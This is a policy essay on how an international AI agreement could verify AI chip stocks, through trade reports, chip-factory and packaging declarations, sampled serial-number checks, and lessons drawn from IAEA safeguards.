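CSET calls the diversion of AI chips to unauthorized countries, including China, "indisputable", but says the exact volume is unknown. In 2025, the researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The top of that range is more than ten times the bottom, so the estimate is better evidence that smuggling is substantial than of how many smuggled chips a Chinese declaration should include.

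Mirror reporting might miss much of the trade in smuggled chips. Suppose a company in Malaysia legally imports 5,000 chips, and the exporting country and Malaysia both report the shipment. The company then secretly sends the chips to China. Malaysia reports no export and China reports no import, so the reports still match. Someone has to compare Malaysia's imports with the chips that are still there to notice the loss.

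*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which Grunewald also co-wrote, describes several ways to do this. In the simplest, auditors pick a random sample of chips and trace each from the manufacturer to its final site. They compare the export license and invoice with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving report. The paper rates this method's effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies.

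On-site inspections rate much higher, but smugglers can deceive inspectors too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines work and, where possible, use a chip's internal cryptographic key to verify its identity.

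Auditors could also pick serial numbers at random, as Baker proposes for inspections, but give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send in those chips. Sixty requests a year would not be a great burden on a site with 20,000 chips. Such a site would replace about 90 chips a year at the rate of about 0.45 percent found in one study of 1,056 data center GPUs.

The paper proposes that owners send the chips to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. China would be unlikely to accept this under a treaty, and even countries friendlier to the United States may object to American checks on their soil. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that inspections of foreign data centers by US officials would challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty. Owners could instead send the chips to a local office of the verification body.

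### Reports that can match

An AI agreement should require the exporting and importing governments to report each shipment in the same units. The best unit is a single chip of a named model, even when it is shipped inside a server. Similarly, a group of government experts recommended in 2025 that states reporting to the UN Register name the model or type of each weapon, because a broad category can hide large differences in capability.

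Both governments should also list the chips' serial numbers. This would keep errors from cancelling out, because a chip from last year's shipment would not match one from this year's.

The two reports also need to give the same date for each transfer. The simplest choice is the day the importer confirms receipt at a declared facility. Until then, the chips would stay on the exporter's account and be marked as in transit, so that every chip is on exactly one country's account on December 31. The exporter would want prompt confirmation so that it could remove the chips from its account. The importer would have reason not to confirm chips that never arrived, because it would then have to account for them.

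An importer could still receive chips and deny it. The carrier's proof of delivery would then be important evidence, and the exporter could stop further shipments until the two sides settled the dispute. Governments would have to report actual deliveries, not licenses, and name the final destination instead of the country on the invoice. They could keep the data from the public, but not from the verification body, which would need it to compare the reports. The advance notices in the draft by Scher and colleagues would also help.

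### Where matching fails

Two governments can hide a transfer from this check by agreeing not to report it. An announcement in mid-2017 revealed that Russia had delivered at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus, but neither country reported them to the UN Register. The omission may have been a mistake, but a deliberate one would have looked the same. For American chips, the manufacturer's sales records provide a third source that the two governments would also have to falsify. These records are less useful if the manufacturer is in one of the two countries and its government is willing to pressure it.

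If the buyer's country has not joined the agreement, only the exporting country files a report. For exports to non-members, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans Schedule 2 chemicals, apart from some weak mixtures and consumer goods, and requires an end-use certificate for Schedule 3 chemicals. An AI agreement could also ban chip exports to non-members. Requiring a certificate instead would be a weaker safeguard, because inspectors would have no right to visit the buyer.

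Chips that stay in the country where they were made don't appear in any trade report. If China makes a million AI chips and installs them all at home, its export and import reports can match every other country's and still omit those chips. The verification body would have to look for them in the records of the factories that made them.

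## Declaring chip fabrication and advanced packaging

Chip factories have records even of chips that never cross a border. If a registry lists every new chip at the factory, before anyone can sell or hide it, the parties need to search only for chips made before the agreement. Factories are also easier to monitor than data centers because there are far fewer of them.

### From wafer to server

An AI chip starts as a blank silicon wafer, a disc 30 centimeters across. A logic factory prints dozens of copies of a processor on it, and a machine cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that most AI chips came from only two or three of its plants, though newer designs are moving to other production lines.

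Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. A list of a factory's machines would let inspectors calculate its maximum output. If ten machines each expose 150 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, and each wafer needs 15 exposures, the factory can finish at most 60,000 wafers a month. Chinese factories can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines and use older ones that need more exposures per wafer, so a declaration should list both kinds.

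Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). Samsung's share had been 15 percent a year earlier. Because shares can shift this quickly, inspectors would need to cover all three companies.

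A packaging plant then joins the processor dies and memory stacks. TSMC also leads in packaging, and its CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) method sets the dies and stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Testers check that the finished chip works. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then put it in a server, which is the least concentrated step.

| Step | What a state could declare | What inspectors could compare it with |
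|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Type, serial number and location of each machine | Suppliers' sales and service records |
| Logic fabrication | Process node (the generation of manufacturing technology), wafers started and finished, customers | Purchases of blank wafers |
| Memory | Number and capacity of HBM stacks, buyers | Packaging plants' receipts |
| Packaging | Capacity, and chips started, finished and scrapped | Dies and memory stacks received |
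| Testing | Serial numbers of chips that pass, number that fail | Packaging output |
| Server assembly | Serial numbers of the chips in each server, destination | Data centers' declarations |

Inspectors would have to follow batches through these steps, because the totals for each step won't match in any one quarter. Epoch AI assumes that a factory finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. If output doubles every year, the wafers finished in a quarter hold about 14 percent more processors than the chips sold in that quarter, even if nobody hides anything.

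Finished chips can also sit in storage. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. A factory declaration should therefore include stocks of dies, memory and finished chips as well as monthly output.

### Article VI

Under Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring of logic and memory fabrication, packaging, testing and assembly, and would track each new AI chip until it was installed in a declared facility. If inspectors could not track a plant's output, or had not yet begun to, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until the Technical Body approved its arrangements.

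The United States and China each have a veto over the Technical Body. Either could use it to keep the other's plants closed by blocking that approval, or to protect one of its own plants by blocking a decision that Article VI covers it. The draft leaves the definition of a covered plant and the monitoring methods to an annex that is not yet written. It does not list what a factory must declare, so the table above goes further than the draft.

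Article VI would restrict sales of chip-making machines more tightly than sales of chips. Parties could normally sell each other AI chips under tracking, but the whole Executive Council would have to agree to any sale of the machines. The reason, according to Scher and colleagues, is that a chip is useful for a few years but a factory can make chips for many more, and a state might join the agreement, build up its factories and then leave. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor machines.

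The Executive Council could also cap annual production, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly. A stock of 20 million chips that last five years needs 4 million replacements a year. The cap should be in H100-equivalents, because the replacements will be faster. However, a cap would leave idle machines in place. If factories could make 10 million chips a year under a cap of 4 million, a country that broke out of the agreement could quickly raise its output.

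If tracking proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning all production of new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to visit factories that make other kinds of chips to confirm that they weren't also making AI chips.

### Three ways out of the account

Baker describes three ways in which a country could make more chips than it declares, with checks for each:

- A declared factory could report too little output. Instruments on its machines or power supply could measure production, and inspectors could compare its purchases of materials with its declared output and watch its gates for unreported shipments.
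- A declared factory could use undeclared machines. Inspectors could look for them, check the building against its declared plan, and monitor purchases and deliveries.
- A country could run an undeclared factory. Intelligence agencies could look for its construction, and a verifier could examine suppliers' sales and demand to inspect a suspected site.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a precedent for monitoring factory exits. For 13 years, it allowed American and Soviet inspectors to do this at certain missile plants in each other's country. They could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile.

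Chips are much harder to stop at a gate. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, and one person can lift it. If each wafer has 60 dies and 70 percent of them work, the carrier contains processors for about 1,000 AI chips. Gate checks would have to cover hand luggage as well as trucks, and would work better as a backup to records kept inside the plant.

An undeclared factory is the least likely of the three routes today. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build one capable of making frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. A state might more easily hide who controls a visible factory. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, was building a network of plants under other companies' names. A factory declaration should therefore name the ultimate owner, as a data center declaration should.

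The customer's name can mislead too. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, another Chinese company, which denied doing business with Huawei. Even an accurate count of TSMC's wafers would not have shown where the dies went.

### Why a wafer count is not a chip count

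Inspectors can calculate how many working processors a logic factory has made:

finished dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of dies that pass testing. Suppose a factory finishes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 dies on each, for a total of 600,000 dies. At a yield of 70 percent, 420,000 of them work, and at 75 percent, 450,000 work. If the factory achieves 75 percent but reports 70, it could set aside 30,000 working dies a month while still reporting its wafer count correctly. If each die went into an H100-class chip, a month's worth would be enough for three clusters of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find.

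A five-point difference in yield is small for the industry. Epoch AI puts typical yields for advanced logic at 50 to 85 percent, depending partly on die size. Across that range, the same 10,000 wafers contain 300,000 to 510,000 working dies.

Yields also tend to rise as engineers learn a new process, so a figure that was accurate in January may be too low by summer. A factory has some freedom in which dies it counts as failures. It can switch off the faulty parts of a damaged die and use the rest in a slower chip, so inspectors would have to see rejected dies destroyed before accepting that they won't be used.

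Most wafers from advanced factories are not used for AI chips. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest American designers of AI chips, used about 10 to 12 percent of the world's advanced logic in 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Phones, PCs and networking equipment took much of the rest. Epoch's quarterly figures add up to about 3.8 million advanced wafers that year. If factories had made AI chips on 1 percent of those wafers and declared them as phone processors, the 38,000 wafers could have supplied about 1.6 million AI dies, assuming 60 dies per wafer and a 70 percent yield.

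### Packaging and memory

Packaging is a better place to count chips because far fewer are lost to defects there. Epoch AI puts the yield of the mature form of CoWoS at 95 to 99 percent, and Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* that TSMC had passed 98 percent by May.

| Stage | Yield | Working units from 600,000 starts | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic fabrication | 50–85% | 300,000–510,000 | 210,000 |
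| Mature packaging | 95–99% | 570,000–594,000 | 24,000 |

A new package design may have a lower yield at first, as happened with the one for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2024. Inspectors could count the finished chips and the rejects instead of relying on yield. At this stage, each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number, so packaging and final testing is the natural place to first enter it in a registry.

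These plants also handle fewer non-AI products. The four American designers used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and about 90 percent of the world's HBM by value. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes both as made almost exclusively for AI. An inspector at a CoWoS plant can therefore treat almost everything as covered, rather than having to pick out the AI wafers from millions of others, as at a logic factory.

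Memory shipments provide a second count of chips, reported by different companies. A B300, one of Nvidia's recent chips, has 288 gigabytes of HBM. Suppose memory makers report sending a packaging plant 28.8 million gigabytes, enough for 100,000 B300s, and the plant reports 90,000 finished chips. At a 98 percent yield, about 1,800 more would have failed. The plant should still have memory for roughly 8,200 chips in its storeroom, which inspectors can check.

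This check depends on knowing the chip model, since the same memory would supply 360,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. But it is hard to defeat, because a plant that hid finished chips would need its memory suppliers to underreport their deliveries by a matching amount. Those suppliers are often in another country. TSMC is Taiwanese, while Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean and Micron is American.

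Declarations of logic die production would still be useful. They would show inspectors how many dies to expect at the packaging plants and reveal any growing stock of unpackaged dies that a country could turn into chips later.

### China's own chain

The cross-check between companies in different countries is weakest in China, where the government has influence over every step. Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, are set to dominate the country's AI server market, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect domestic chips to displace Nvidia and AMD almost entirely. Shanghai-based SMIC is the main Chinese maker of advanced logic chips.

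Memory has been the main constraint on China's AI chip production. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that same month, enough for 875,000 chips with eight stacks each. Companies have probably used many of them since, but China's baseline declaration should include any that remain. Otherwise, a factory could use old memory to make new chips, and inspectors would have no recent purchase to find.

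Chinese companies are now trying to make their own. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary working memory, began mass production of its fifth-generation technology in September. HBM is harder to make, and *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in November that no Chinese company yet made it in volume. Yet Huawei was already shipping HBM under its own name without disclosing who had made it. The memory could have come from an old stockpile, a factory that outsiders have not identified or somewhere else. A declaration that named the plant that made each batch would establish the source, if inspectors could visit that plant.

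The supply chain is also changing quickly. Ma reports that Huawei has brought its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. If an agreement took two years to negotiate, it would have to cover a larger Chinese industry than the one its drafters first studied.

Wasil and colleagues recommend factory inspections to establish how many chips a country makes. Inspections in China would have to be unusually thorough, with inspectors doing their own counts at SMIC, the memory plants and the packaging plants.

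### Taiwan's place in the agreement

The most important factories for the account are in Taiwan, which most governments, including Washington, don't recognize as a state. Beijing claims it as part of China and would probably object to Taiwan signing as a country. If the treaty required each party to declare the chips made on "its territory", Beijing might claim the right to declare TSMC's output, and Taipei would surely refuse to supply the figures.

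Scher and colleagues point to how the IAEA has handled Taiwan, which is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan could likewise accept the rules of an AI agreement in its own declaration and admit inspectors under a separate arrangement.

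The precedent has held for more than half a century, but it owes much of its success to American pressure. Taiwan ran a secret nuclear weapons program while under these safeguards, and ended it in 1988 after a senior scientist defected to the United States with evidence and Washington intervened. The United States would have similar influence over chips, since TSMC's largest customers are American.

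China is one of many members of the IAEA, but under the draft AI agreement it would share control of the Technical Body and see all of the Body's data. Taiwan would give details of its most valuable industry to a government that threatens to take the island by force. One compromise would be to send inspectors from third countries and limit the information that leaves the factory to chip models, quantities and serial numbers.

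### Trade secrets

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and outside estimates differ. Epoch AI uses a range of 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month for the end of 2026, while AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000. TSMC is also developing a method that packages chips on large panels instead of round wafers. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's whole supply chain is under a gag order about the work.

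Yields are especially sensitive because they would help competitors estimate TSMC's costs and customers bargain over price. Another advantage of counting chips after packaging is that inspectors who have a list of finished chips and have watched the rejects being destroyed don't need to know the logic factory's yield, let alone its recipes. Customer orders would be harder to protect, since a rise in output of one chip model would reveal its designer's plans months before the chips went on sale.

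A company's published accounts allow a rough check of its declared production without revealing new secrets. TSMC reports its revenue from each process node, and Epoch AI divides this by an estimated price per wafer. For the last quarter of 2025, dividing $8.01 billion in revenue from the 3-nanometer node by $20,000 a wafer gives about 400,000 wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000. The two estimates differed by 13 percent in the first quarter, so the method could catch only large false declarations. It would not work for a company that keeps these revenues private.

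### If production spreads

Demand is already leading companies other than TSMC to take on more packaging. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) describes growth at outside packaging companies and competition from Intel's technology. TSMC plans to reach 260,000 wafers a month by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI. More plants would require more inspectors and lead to more shipments of unfinished parts. Some dies made in Arizona, for example, still go to Taiwan for packaging, so trade reports should cover unpackaged dies as well as finished chips.

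If equipment makers had to report their orders, though, the verification body would know about a new packaging line well before the line packaged its first chip. The equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

A bigger problem is that the products may change. *China's AI chips hit three walls* (Li, 2026) describes a Chinese industry turning to new kinds of 3D memory and packaging to make up for its weaker manufacturing. Some American AI chips, such as those from Cerebras, already do without HBM by keeping memory on the processor. A treaty that defined an AI chip by its HBM, or a packaging plant by its CoWoS wafers, would miss these designs. The treaty should define AI chips by computing performance and use HBM as a clue to where they are likely to be.

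Tracking also becomes less reliable if small numbers of weaker chips become dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert factories to become feasible eventually as the computing power needed for a violation falls, because the factories could be smaller and simpler. But these factories would still be easier to find than the small data centers that could use their chips, so the parties would probably lose track of the data centers first.

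## What inspectors can certify: correctness and completeness

The parties mainly want a verification body to tell them whether they can trust a state's declaration. It can draw on factory records, trade reports and site visits to decide. The IAEA makes this judgment once a year for each state under safeguards. Its staff write an evaluation, senior managers review it, and the Director General gives the agency's board the conclusion, which is a single sentence for most states. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

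When the agency concludes that a state's *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, it has found the declaration correct. The broader conclusion, that *all* nuclear material did, means it also found no sign that anything was missing from the declaration.

### Checking a list by sample

Inspectors can measure correctness. Suppose a share d of the chips on a register are missing, and inspectors pick n serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Each pick has a chance of 1 − d of landing on a chip that is there, so:

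chance of finding at least one missing chip ≈ 1 − (1 − d)^n

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, 299 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

| Share missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Missing chips in a register of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 100 |

The number of checks inspectors need hardly depends on the length of the register. For the same chance of discovering that 1 percent of the chips are missing, they need about 299 checks whether the register lists 20,000 chips or 2 million. But 1 percent is 200 chips in the smaller register and 20,000 in the larger one, so a large country could lose far more chips than a small one and face the same risk of discovery. The verification body should therefore base its sample size on the number of missing chips that would matter,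 not on a fixed percentage.

A clean result doesn't prove that every chip is there. If 0.5 percent were missing, 299 checks would still find nothing about 22 percent of the time. The IAEA accepts a similar margin. According to Baker, it aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material.

The formula also assumes that inspectors sample at random from the whole register. Suppose a country has 50 equal sites, and all its missing chips, 1 percent of the total, came from one of them. If inspectors visit five sites and check 60 chips at each, they make 300 checks but have only a 10 percent chance of visiting the site with the missing chips. If they instead draw 299 chips at random from the national register and check each one at its listed site, they have the full 95 percent chance of finding that a chip is missing, but they must visit nearly all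 50 sites and spend much more on travel.

Timing is another problem. The IAEA sets the interval between inspections, usually one, three or twelve months, by how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into a bomb. An AI inspectorate could set its interval by how quickly missing chips could break a training limit. If 1 percent of the chips were missing from a site with 100,000 H100s, those 1,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks at half speed. An annual check might find the gap 11 months too late. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it within three weeks, inspectors would need to make about 5,200 chip checks a year at that site, so most of the checks would probably have to be remote.

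### What a serial number proves

A successful check proves that an object with the right number was in the right place at that moment. A replica could pass unless inspectors also test that the chip works. The check doesn't show where the chip was last week or what it has been computing.

An operator who can't produce a chip may say it has just left for another site. Baker suggests requiring data centers and warehouses to hold chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that inspectors always have enough chips to check. The IAEA has a similar rule for some nuclear plants, which must declare certain material on arrival and keep it for a set time.

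Inspectors who sample from the register cannot detect chips that a state left off it, because they have no list of those chips to sample from.

### From declared material to the whole state

For about two decades, the IAEA mostly checked correctness. Richard Hooper, a former safeguards official, wrote for the IAEA (2003) that inspectors verified a new member's first report location by location and tacitly assumed it was complete. They followed detailed criteria that set how often to visit each type of plant and took little account of the rest of the country.

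The discovery of Iraq's secret program ended that assumption. Between 1991 and 1993, the agency's board asked the Director General to verify both the correctness and completeness of declarations, beginning with South Africa's. At the end of 1993 the agency started Programme 93+2, which Hooper managed. It was named for its starting year and the two years it was supposed to take.

The program's staff thought existing agreements already allowed the agency to introduce some of their proposals, including environmental sampling, satellite imagery and earlier reporting of design information. They thought others might need new authority, and these became the Additional Protocol in 1997. In March 1995, before negotiations on the protocol began, the board restated its position that safeguards should cover the completeness of declarations as well as their correctness, to give credible assurance "of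 the absence of undeclared nuclear activities".

### Did the old agreements already allow this?

The IAEA interprets its standard safeguards agreement as covering nuclear material that a state leaves off its list. *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013) bases this on the agreement's second paragraph, which gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities.

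Critics, including the legal scholar Daniel Joyner and the Iranian government, read the agreement more narrowly, arguing that its detailed provisions are about accounting for declared material. One provision defines the technical conclusion of the agency's work as a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each material balance area, and a secret plant isn't in any such area. Baker similarly writes that states originally designed these agreements to verify known facilities, not to find hidden ones.

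The Additional Protocol seems to support the critics, since an agency that already had full authority would hardly need a new treaty. The agency answers that it had the right to look into completeness but lacked the tools. The old agreements allow "special inspections" beyond the usual places, but in practice the agency asks for one only when it already has credible evidence of a violation. In 1993 it requested access to two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

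The text supports the agency's view of what safeguards cover, but it also supports the critics' point that its drafters included few provisions for finding anything hidden. The agency's practice reflects both points. It claims the right to verify completeness in every state with a comprehensive agreement, but draws a conclusion about completeness only in states that also have the protocol in force.

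An AI agreement could avoid decades of argument by stating in its main text that inspectors must verify completeness, and by giving them the access to do it.

### Working backward from a violation

The agency now uses a method called the state-level concept. For each state, analysts list every technically plausible way it could get material for a bomb, without judging whether the government wants one. A state that has only a reactor, for example, could remove spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a secret plant. So inspectors would look for signs of such a plant, perhaps by taking environmental samples at research institutes.

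The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how analysts estimate the time each path would take. They call two years or less "near term" and five years or more "long term". Paths that are short or involve the most sensitive material get higher detection goals and more inspections.

Some governments, Russia above all, objected that the agency could use this approach to single out states on the basis of foreign intelligence. The agency replied in 2013 that it assesses states on technical factors, such as their nuclear industry and their record of cooperation, and not on political ones. The worry was still reasonable, because assessing a state's record of cooperation requires some judgment. The agency has since standardized the method, and by mid-2025 it had applied the new version to 45 states.

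An AI body could make the same kind of list. A country without chip factories could divert chips from a declared hall, smuggle them in, or buy gaming chips in bulk. But all these paths would count as near term, because smuggled chips can be running within weeks of arrival, so the body would have to sort the paths by weeks and months instead of years.

### How the IAEA judges completeness

Analysts compare a state's declarations with inspection results, trade data, scientific papers, news reports, satellite images and information from other governments. If two of these conflict, the analysts ask the state to explain. Hooper lists the points they must settle before calling a declaration complete. The table gives several of these points, each with a possible AI counterpart.

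| What IAEA analysts have to establish | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Present and planned nuclear activities fit together | Declared chips, power supplies and construction plans fit together |
| Production, imports and stocks of material match its declared use | Factory output and imports match the chips declared, exported and destroyed |
| Equipment imports suit the declared program | Purchases of fast switches and cooling units suit the declared sites |
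| Closed plants are in the declared condition | Retired data centers have no chips and draw little power |
| Analysts have identified every plausible path to a bomb | Analysts have identified every plausible path to an undeclared cluster |
| No serious question remains open | The same |

The last row gives the agency a reason to keep asking, but it also makes the result depend on the state's help. Hooper warns that checking a first declaration may require access to people and places that a state has no legal duty to provide. North Korea cooperated well at first, then less and less as problems surfaced, and in 2003 the agency still couldn't conclude whether the country's first report was complete.

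When all the evidence is consistent, the agency draws the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. This conclusion rests on a weaker finding, that the agency has seen no indication of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities. It hasn't searched every building, and it doesn't claim to have proved that none contains a secret plant.

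For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both agreements in force. For 2025, the number was again 75, with evaluations still under way in 63 other states, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The conclusion therefore covered 54 percent of these 138 states.

The backlog has hardly changed in years. Baker reports 62 unfinished evaluations for 2019 and 60 for 2021. Many of these states have little or no nuclear industry, so an unfinished evaluation doesn't mean that the agency suspects a secret program. But the backlog does show that a careful agency can take years to conclude that it has found nothing. An AI agreement probably wouldn't produce a verdict on completeness in its first year.

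### Where the leads came from

The IAEA's routine work has a poor record of finding hidden sites. Baker examined the four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Its ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely with tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the agency was using special powers from the UN Security Council after a war.

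Almost all of these cases involve states without an Additional Protocol in force, so they are better evidence about the old system than about the new one. Baker found no known case of a state trying to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while applying the protocol. The protocol may have deterred such attempts, or there may have been too few would-be cheats to test it.

Routine inspections have also exposed omissions indirectly. During its first inspections in North Korea, the agency measured declared material and found that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. An AI inspectorate might get a similar clue from a data center whose purchase records list 12,000 chips when the register lists 8,000.

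Intelligence agencies still need the inspectors because other governments may dismiss a tip from Washington or Beijing as propaganda. A report from an international team that has been inside the building is harder to dismiss. An AI inspection body should therefore have a formal channel for tips and the right to act on them. It can't count on receiving tips, since no nuclear treaty obliges governments to share intelligence and an agency may keep quiet to protect a source.

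### What an AI body could honestly say

An AI verification body could use three findings, each with its own standard of evidence.

| Finding | What the body would need | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Declared chips are present" | A random check drawn from the whole register | Whether there are unlisted chips, and what the listed ones computed |
| "No indication of undeclared clusters above size X" | Chip accounts, imagery, access to suspicious buildings and answers to all serious questions | Smaller clusters, and large ones hidden well enough to leave no trace |
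| No conclusion | A stated reason, such as refused access or an unfinished evaluation | Whether the declaration is true |

Inspectors should report the first finding with its date and sample size. They might report that on June 30 they picked 299 chips at random from the register and found them all, and that this check had at least a 95 percent chance of exposing a shortfall of 1 percent or more. Readers could then see that the check would probably have missed a shortfall of 0.2 percent.

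Governments may prefer a shorter version, which can badly mislead. The IAEA's annual statement for 2021 concluded that Iran's "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", even though the agency had already found unexplained uranium particles at undeclared sites there. The sentence was accurate, but a reader who missed the word "declared" could have concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

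The same difficulty arises when a state declares that it has no covered clusters. Inspectors have no listed chips to count, so the declaration is correct only if it is complete. The body shouldn't certify it as correct merely because no listed chip is missing.

For the second finding, the body has to choose X. If it relied on satellites, X would be about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Good chip accounts and reports from employees could justify a lower X. The body should also publish the number of chips it can't account for, because a statement about large clusters alone would leave out smaller ones. If X were 10,000 and up to 160,000 chips were unexplained, a state could have 16 hidden clusters just under X.

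How much a finding of "no indication" should reassure the other parties depends on how thoroughly the inspection body searched and how well it can detect what is hidden. Suppose the other parties think there is a 10 percent chance that a state has a hidden cluster. The table shows the probability they should assign after a search that finds nothing, assuming no false alarms.

| Chance that the search would find a hidden cluster | Chance that the state still has one |
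|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

In the last row, the search has barely changed anything, yet the published sentence would be the same as in the first row. A body that can't estimate its chance of success could test itself by having a cooperative government set up a cluster in an undisclosed place and seeing whether its analysts find it. A few such exercises would give a rough figure, which would be better than none, although a cluster hidden for a friendly test would be easier to find than one a government was really trying to conceal.

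### Withholding a finding

The IAEA can withhold a conclusion about a state for lack of evidence, without proving a violation. In mid-2025, thirteen states had an old form of agreement that exempts countries with very little nuclear material from filing a first inventory and suspends the agency's right to check. The agency drew conclusions about such states for years, but has now stopped because it has no sound basis for them.

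War can also keep inspectors from getting the evidence they need. The agency again couldn't draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. It did reach the narrower conclusion, as Australia's delegation noted in *Agenda item 5(c)* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026), and found nothing that raised a proliferation concern.

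In Iran, the IAEA could no longer draw even the narrower conclusion. Inspectors left in June 2025 after Israeli and American attacks, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency warned Iran in January 2026 that without reports and access it couldn't conclude that declared material was still in peaceful use. By early June, inspectors had been able to visit only one declared site in the latest reporting period, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. For 2025 the agency drew no conclusion about material at several other facilities. That material included about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

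The IAEA's Director General told its board that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material at the damaged sites (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors can normally rely on an earlier measurement if cameras and seals show that nobody has touched the container since. Without that evidence, they have to measure again. Iran still hadn't let them inspect one enrichment plant or see its design by mid-November, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

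After a similar gap, AI inspectors could recount the chips in a declared hall within days and again confirm that the declared chips are present. They could not recover what the chips had computed during the gap, so any statement about the chips' use would have to exclude those months.

Inspectors should therefore always give a reason when they report "no conclusion". Ukraine and Iran both lack the broader conclusion, but for very different reasons, which a list of names alone would not show. A state also needs to know what it can do to regain the finding.

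The IAEA renews its conclusions every year, so it can withdraw one by not repeating it. An AI body should use a shorter period because, at recent growth rates, a finding from January may cover less than half of the chips that exist in December. If each finding expired with the 90-day register update, a state that stopped cooperating would lose its certificate within three months, without anyone having to accuse it of cheating.

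The body's staff should also be able to publish, withhold or withdraw a finding without a vote. Otherwise, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could veto an unfavorable finding about itself. At the IAEA, staff draw conclusions from their own findings and report them to the board.

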